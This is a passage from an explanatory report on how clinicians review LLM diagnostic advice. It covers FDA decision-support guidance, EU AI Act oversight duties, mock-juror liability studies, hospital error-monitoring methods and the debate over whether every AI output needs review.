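| Segmented review with source links | She can check each claim more easily | About 11 seconds a step in school mathematics | Students and laypeople found more errors | It doesn't reveal what the rationale leaves out |

These measures act at different points, so a hospital could combine them. It might require an independent judgement before decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a valve replacement, and use warnings to choose which other cases need a closer look. The order would matter, because if the physician correctly records "moderate stenosis" and then sees the AI's "severe" with a green light beside it, the light gives her another reason to change her answer. The software could instead ask her to compare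 the two diagnoses with the ultrasound report before it shows the rating.

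## What do regulators, courts and hospitals expect of clinician review?

Whether a clinician can check an AI's advice also matters in law. In the United States, it helps determine whether a developer needs permission to sell the software. The European Union will require developers to design medical AI so that people can oversee it. If a patient is harmed, a jury may ask how the doctor checked the advice.

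### When US software escapes device regulation

Software that helps diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require developers to get clearance or approval before selling it. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

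Exempt software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as test results, written reports and guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing her judgement. The developer must also intend the software to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

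The LLM in the aortic stenosis case reads the ultrasound report and not the images, so the rule about images probably wouldn't exclude it. Its single diagnosis is a bigger problem, because FDA treats one specific diagnosis or treatment as a directive, while it accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, as a recommendation. But the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

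An arrhythmia or anaemia could well explain the woman's breathlessness too, so a single diagnosis isn't appropriate. But an LLM that overlooked both would present stenosis as the only option, and its advice would look like the kind FDA has agreed to leave alone. The National Law Review points out that FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether a recommendation was the only appropriate one.

To help clinicians review recommendations independently, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what patient information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and any missing or unexpected data. Showing missing data could alert a physician that nobody ordered a blood count, but it wouldn't help if the LLM had the blood count and ignored it.

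None of this requires evidence that clinicians catch errors. FDA asks whether the developer intends the software to make review possible, and suggests only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

The previous version of the guidance dates from September 2022, and the consultancy Innolitics reproduces much of its text. The main changes for clinician review are these:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
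|---|---|---|
| One specific diagnosis or treatment | A device | Still a device, but FDA won't enforce the rules if it is the only appropriate option |
| Risk score for a particular disease | A device | FDA won't enforce the rules for some scores, such as the risk of future heart problems |
| Time-critical decisions | A device, because the software directs the clinician and she has no time to review its basis | A device, because she has no time to review its basis |
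| Explaining the basis for advice | Plain-language background | The same, but without "information overload" and with the most relevant information first |

In 2022, FDA also warned that clinicians may be more prone to automation bias when software gives them one answer instead of a list. FDA dropped this warning from the new version. The evidence for it was mixed, since radiologists in a study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong diagnoses more often from a list of five than from a brief answer. FDA's advice on information overload fits the evidence better, and amounts to recommending progressive disclosure.

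FDA still holds that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users have no time to consider other information. The experiments on time limits support this only modestly. In the FDA webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list products that remain devices, including alarms for stroke and sepsis and a tool that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours.

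These examples all concern urgent illness. A routine referral doesn't seem to count as a time-critical decision, even if reading a long rationale would take up much of the visit. In its examples of exempt software, FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training".

### Automation bias in EU law

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises the Act's requirement that developers design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for faults, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The law calls this tendency automation bias.

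Awareness is a weak remedy for the same reason that training is. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that a duty to raise awareness is hard to enforce. It also argues that the law concentrates on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides whether the physician has two minutes or ten.

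Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as it must for the vast majority, including decision-support software. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to a European Parliament summary, they will now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems.

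The duties could also change before then. MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, is now pressing for a single set of rules in the revision of EU device law. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and device law, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. If that becomes law, hospitals would share a responsibility that Article 14 places mainly on developers.

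### What mock jurors rewarded

Most US malpractice cases end in a settlement or take years to resolve, so researchers use invented cases to study how jurors might react to AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes one such experiment, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In it, 282 adults read about a patient with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give a drug that can worsen bleeding in the brain, so the doctor first ordered a scan to rule out bleeding. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

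In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist looked first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of the 142 participants who read about a single reading (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) for the double reading. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33.

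The radiologist's mistake and the patient's outcome were the same in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the procedure. In the researchers' earlier work, participants sided with the patient about as often when the radiologist had used no AI as they did here after a double reading. Reading the scan independently first therefore seems to have removed the extra blame for overruling an AI that was right, though this comparison is between separate experiments.

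AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports a suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. This explanation fits the scenario poorly, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Participants may have thought that two readings are more careful than one. A third version, in which the radiologist did both readings after seeing the AI's flag, would show whether the number of readings or their order made the difference.

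A real jury would also hear lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case before deciding. The AI in this scenario was right, so the result doesn't show whether a double reading would protect a radiologist who missed something the AI missed too.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that reading twice may take longer. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day and a second look takes two minutes. Looking twice at every scan would add 100 minutes a day. Looking again only when the AI disagrees with her, say on 10% of scans, would add ten minutes, but she would not recheck a scan if both she and the AI had missed a bleed.

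In theory, the double reading might prevent anchoring and reduce automation bias, but the experiment measured only blame. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, doctors did no better when they judged the heart sounds first. A hospital that requires two recorded readings could therefore improve its position in court without making its patients safer. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that some ways of working with AI would probably improve radiologists' accuracy, but that researchers still have to test them.

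The threat of a lawsuit can also encourage overreliance. In the team's earlier experiments, people blamed a radiologist less for a wrong reading when the AI had agreed with it. An unsure radiologist can therefore protect herself by following the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says patients then face anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests. Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, so hospitals have a legal as well as a medical reason to measure it.

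### What a hospital can do that a reviewer can't

A hospital can estimate how many errors its physicians miss in AI drafts by planting known errors in a small share of them. Airports have done something similar for years with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether screeners notice them. In a hospital, the software would have to reveal and remove each planted error before anyone could act on it.

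The planted errors should resemble the ones that survive review in practice, such as omissions and wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital that planted only invented diagnoses would overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It also needs to plant enough errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 39% to 78%, and if they catch 60 of 100, it runs from 50% to 69%. The narrower interval is precise enough to judge a department, but few physicians would see 100 planted errors in a reasonable time.

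When a hospital compares raw drafts with signed records, a second reader can also help it estimate how many real errors nobody found. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors in a batch of drafts and a second reader, working separately, finds 25, including 15 of the same ones. The second reader caught half of the errors the first reviewer found, so 25 is probably about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 50. Together they found 40, so both missed about ten. The true number is probably higher, because an error that reads smoothly is likely to fool both readers.

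A hospital can also notice a failing system sooner than any one physician. Suppose an LLM's error rate rises from 2% to 6%, and physicians notice 60% of its errors. A physician who reviews 20 outputs a week goes from noticing about one error a month to about three, which could easily be chance. If 50 such physicians report the errors they notice, the hospital's weekly count rises from 12 to 36.

Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers use tools that track changes in how often the AI reports a disease and in which groups of patients. If the share of patients with "severe stenosis" doubles in the week after a software update, someone should investigate. Such tools wouldn't reveal a fault that had been there from the start, because nothing would change. To find that kind of fault, the hospital has to compare the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses.

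Limits on workload have a precedent in laboratory medicine. Under US federal rules, a technician who screens cervical smears and other cell samples may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and the laboratory must have at least 10% of the negative cervical cases examined again. A hospital could set a similar limit for AI output. If a proper check takes five minutes and a physician has an hour a day for it, she can review 12 rationales a day. If the LLM produces more than that, the hospital would have to choose openly between paying for more reviewing time, using the LLM less and accepting that some output goes unchecked.

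Finally, a hospital can set rules for when the AI must defer, passing the case to a clinician without recommending anything. These rules might apply when a necessary test is missing, when two results conflict or when the patient belongs to a group nobody has tested the AI on. In the anticoagulant case, a rule requiring a recent kidney test and a current medication list would have covered both problems, if the software had applied it reliably. Like a checklist, such rules cover only problems someone has foreseen.

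### Should a clinician review every output?

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that clinician review may soon do more harm than good. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their case. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. They also blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to overrule software even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among experts. They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the four have financial interests in AI companies.

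Some of the evidence described earlier fits their argument. The doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' study did worse than the AI while it was reliable, and the Kenyan clinicians rarely followed correct alerts in full.

A calculation shows why review becomes harder to justify as AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if:

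(1 − a) × c > a × f

The table assumes that she corrects half of the errors.

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers she can spoil before review lowers accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 5 | 0.5% |

If an AI is 99% accurate, a reviewer who wrongly overrules it in one case out of 100 does more harm than good by this measure, which counts all mistakes equally. But if the errors she corrects would have sent stroke patients home, and her own mistakes lead only to extra scans, each correction might be worth ten of her mistakes. She could then wrongly change about 5% of the AI's right answers before her review did net harm.

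The experiments may also understate what clinicians contribute. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. In a written case, the AI and the physician have the same facts, but a physician in a clinic can learn things that aren't in the record. If the woman with stenosis mentions that she fainted while sitting in an armchair, an arrhythmia becomes more likely, but the LLM can't use that detail unless someone enters it.

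Another argument for universal review is that a system may fail rarely but badly. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, review lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points while the AI was reliable and raised it by 58 when the AI was wrong about every sound. Review would therefore raise average accuracy only if the AI were in that failed state more than about 13% of the time, and no hospital would tolerate a system that failed that often. Switching off the failing AI would have been better still, since people did better without it than with it. Rare breakdowns are therefore at least as good an argument for monitoring by the hospital as for review by clinicians. But monitoring takes time to reveal a fault and won't catch isolated errors, such as a diagnosis copied from one patient's old letter, so the clinician may be the only check on those.

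The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it. One reason to agree is that a patient who is harmed needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. But being accountable doesn't make a physician more likely to find an error in the AI's output. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, because they are better placed than a hurried physician to detect faults.

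A compromise is to review only some outputs. Suppose an LLM would be wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the hospital's deferral rules send 200 cases to clinicians, including 30 of those 50. The other 800 contain 20 errors (2.5%), and physicians have more time for the difficult cases. That error rate might be acceptable without review for the timing of a routine follow-up, but it plainly isn't for a valve replacement. The hospital would also need to check a random sample of the 800 to know if the rate had risen.

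US law makes it harder to drop the review altogether. FDA's exemption from its device requirements depends on a professional being able to review the basis for each recommendation and not relying primarily on the software. A developer whose LLM was meant to work without that review would have to meet those requirements.
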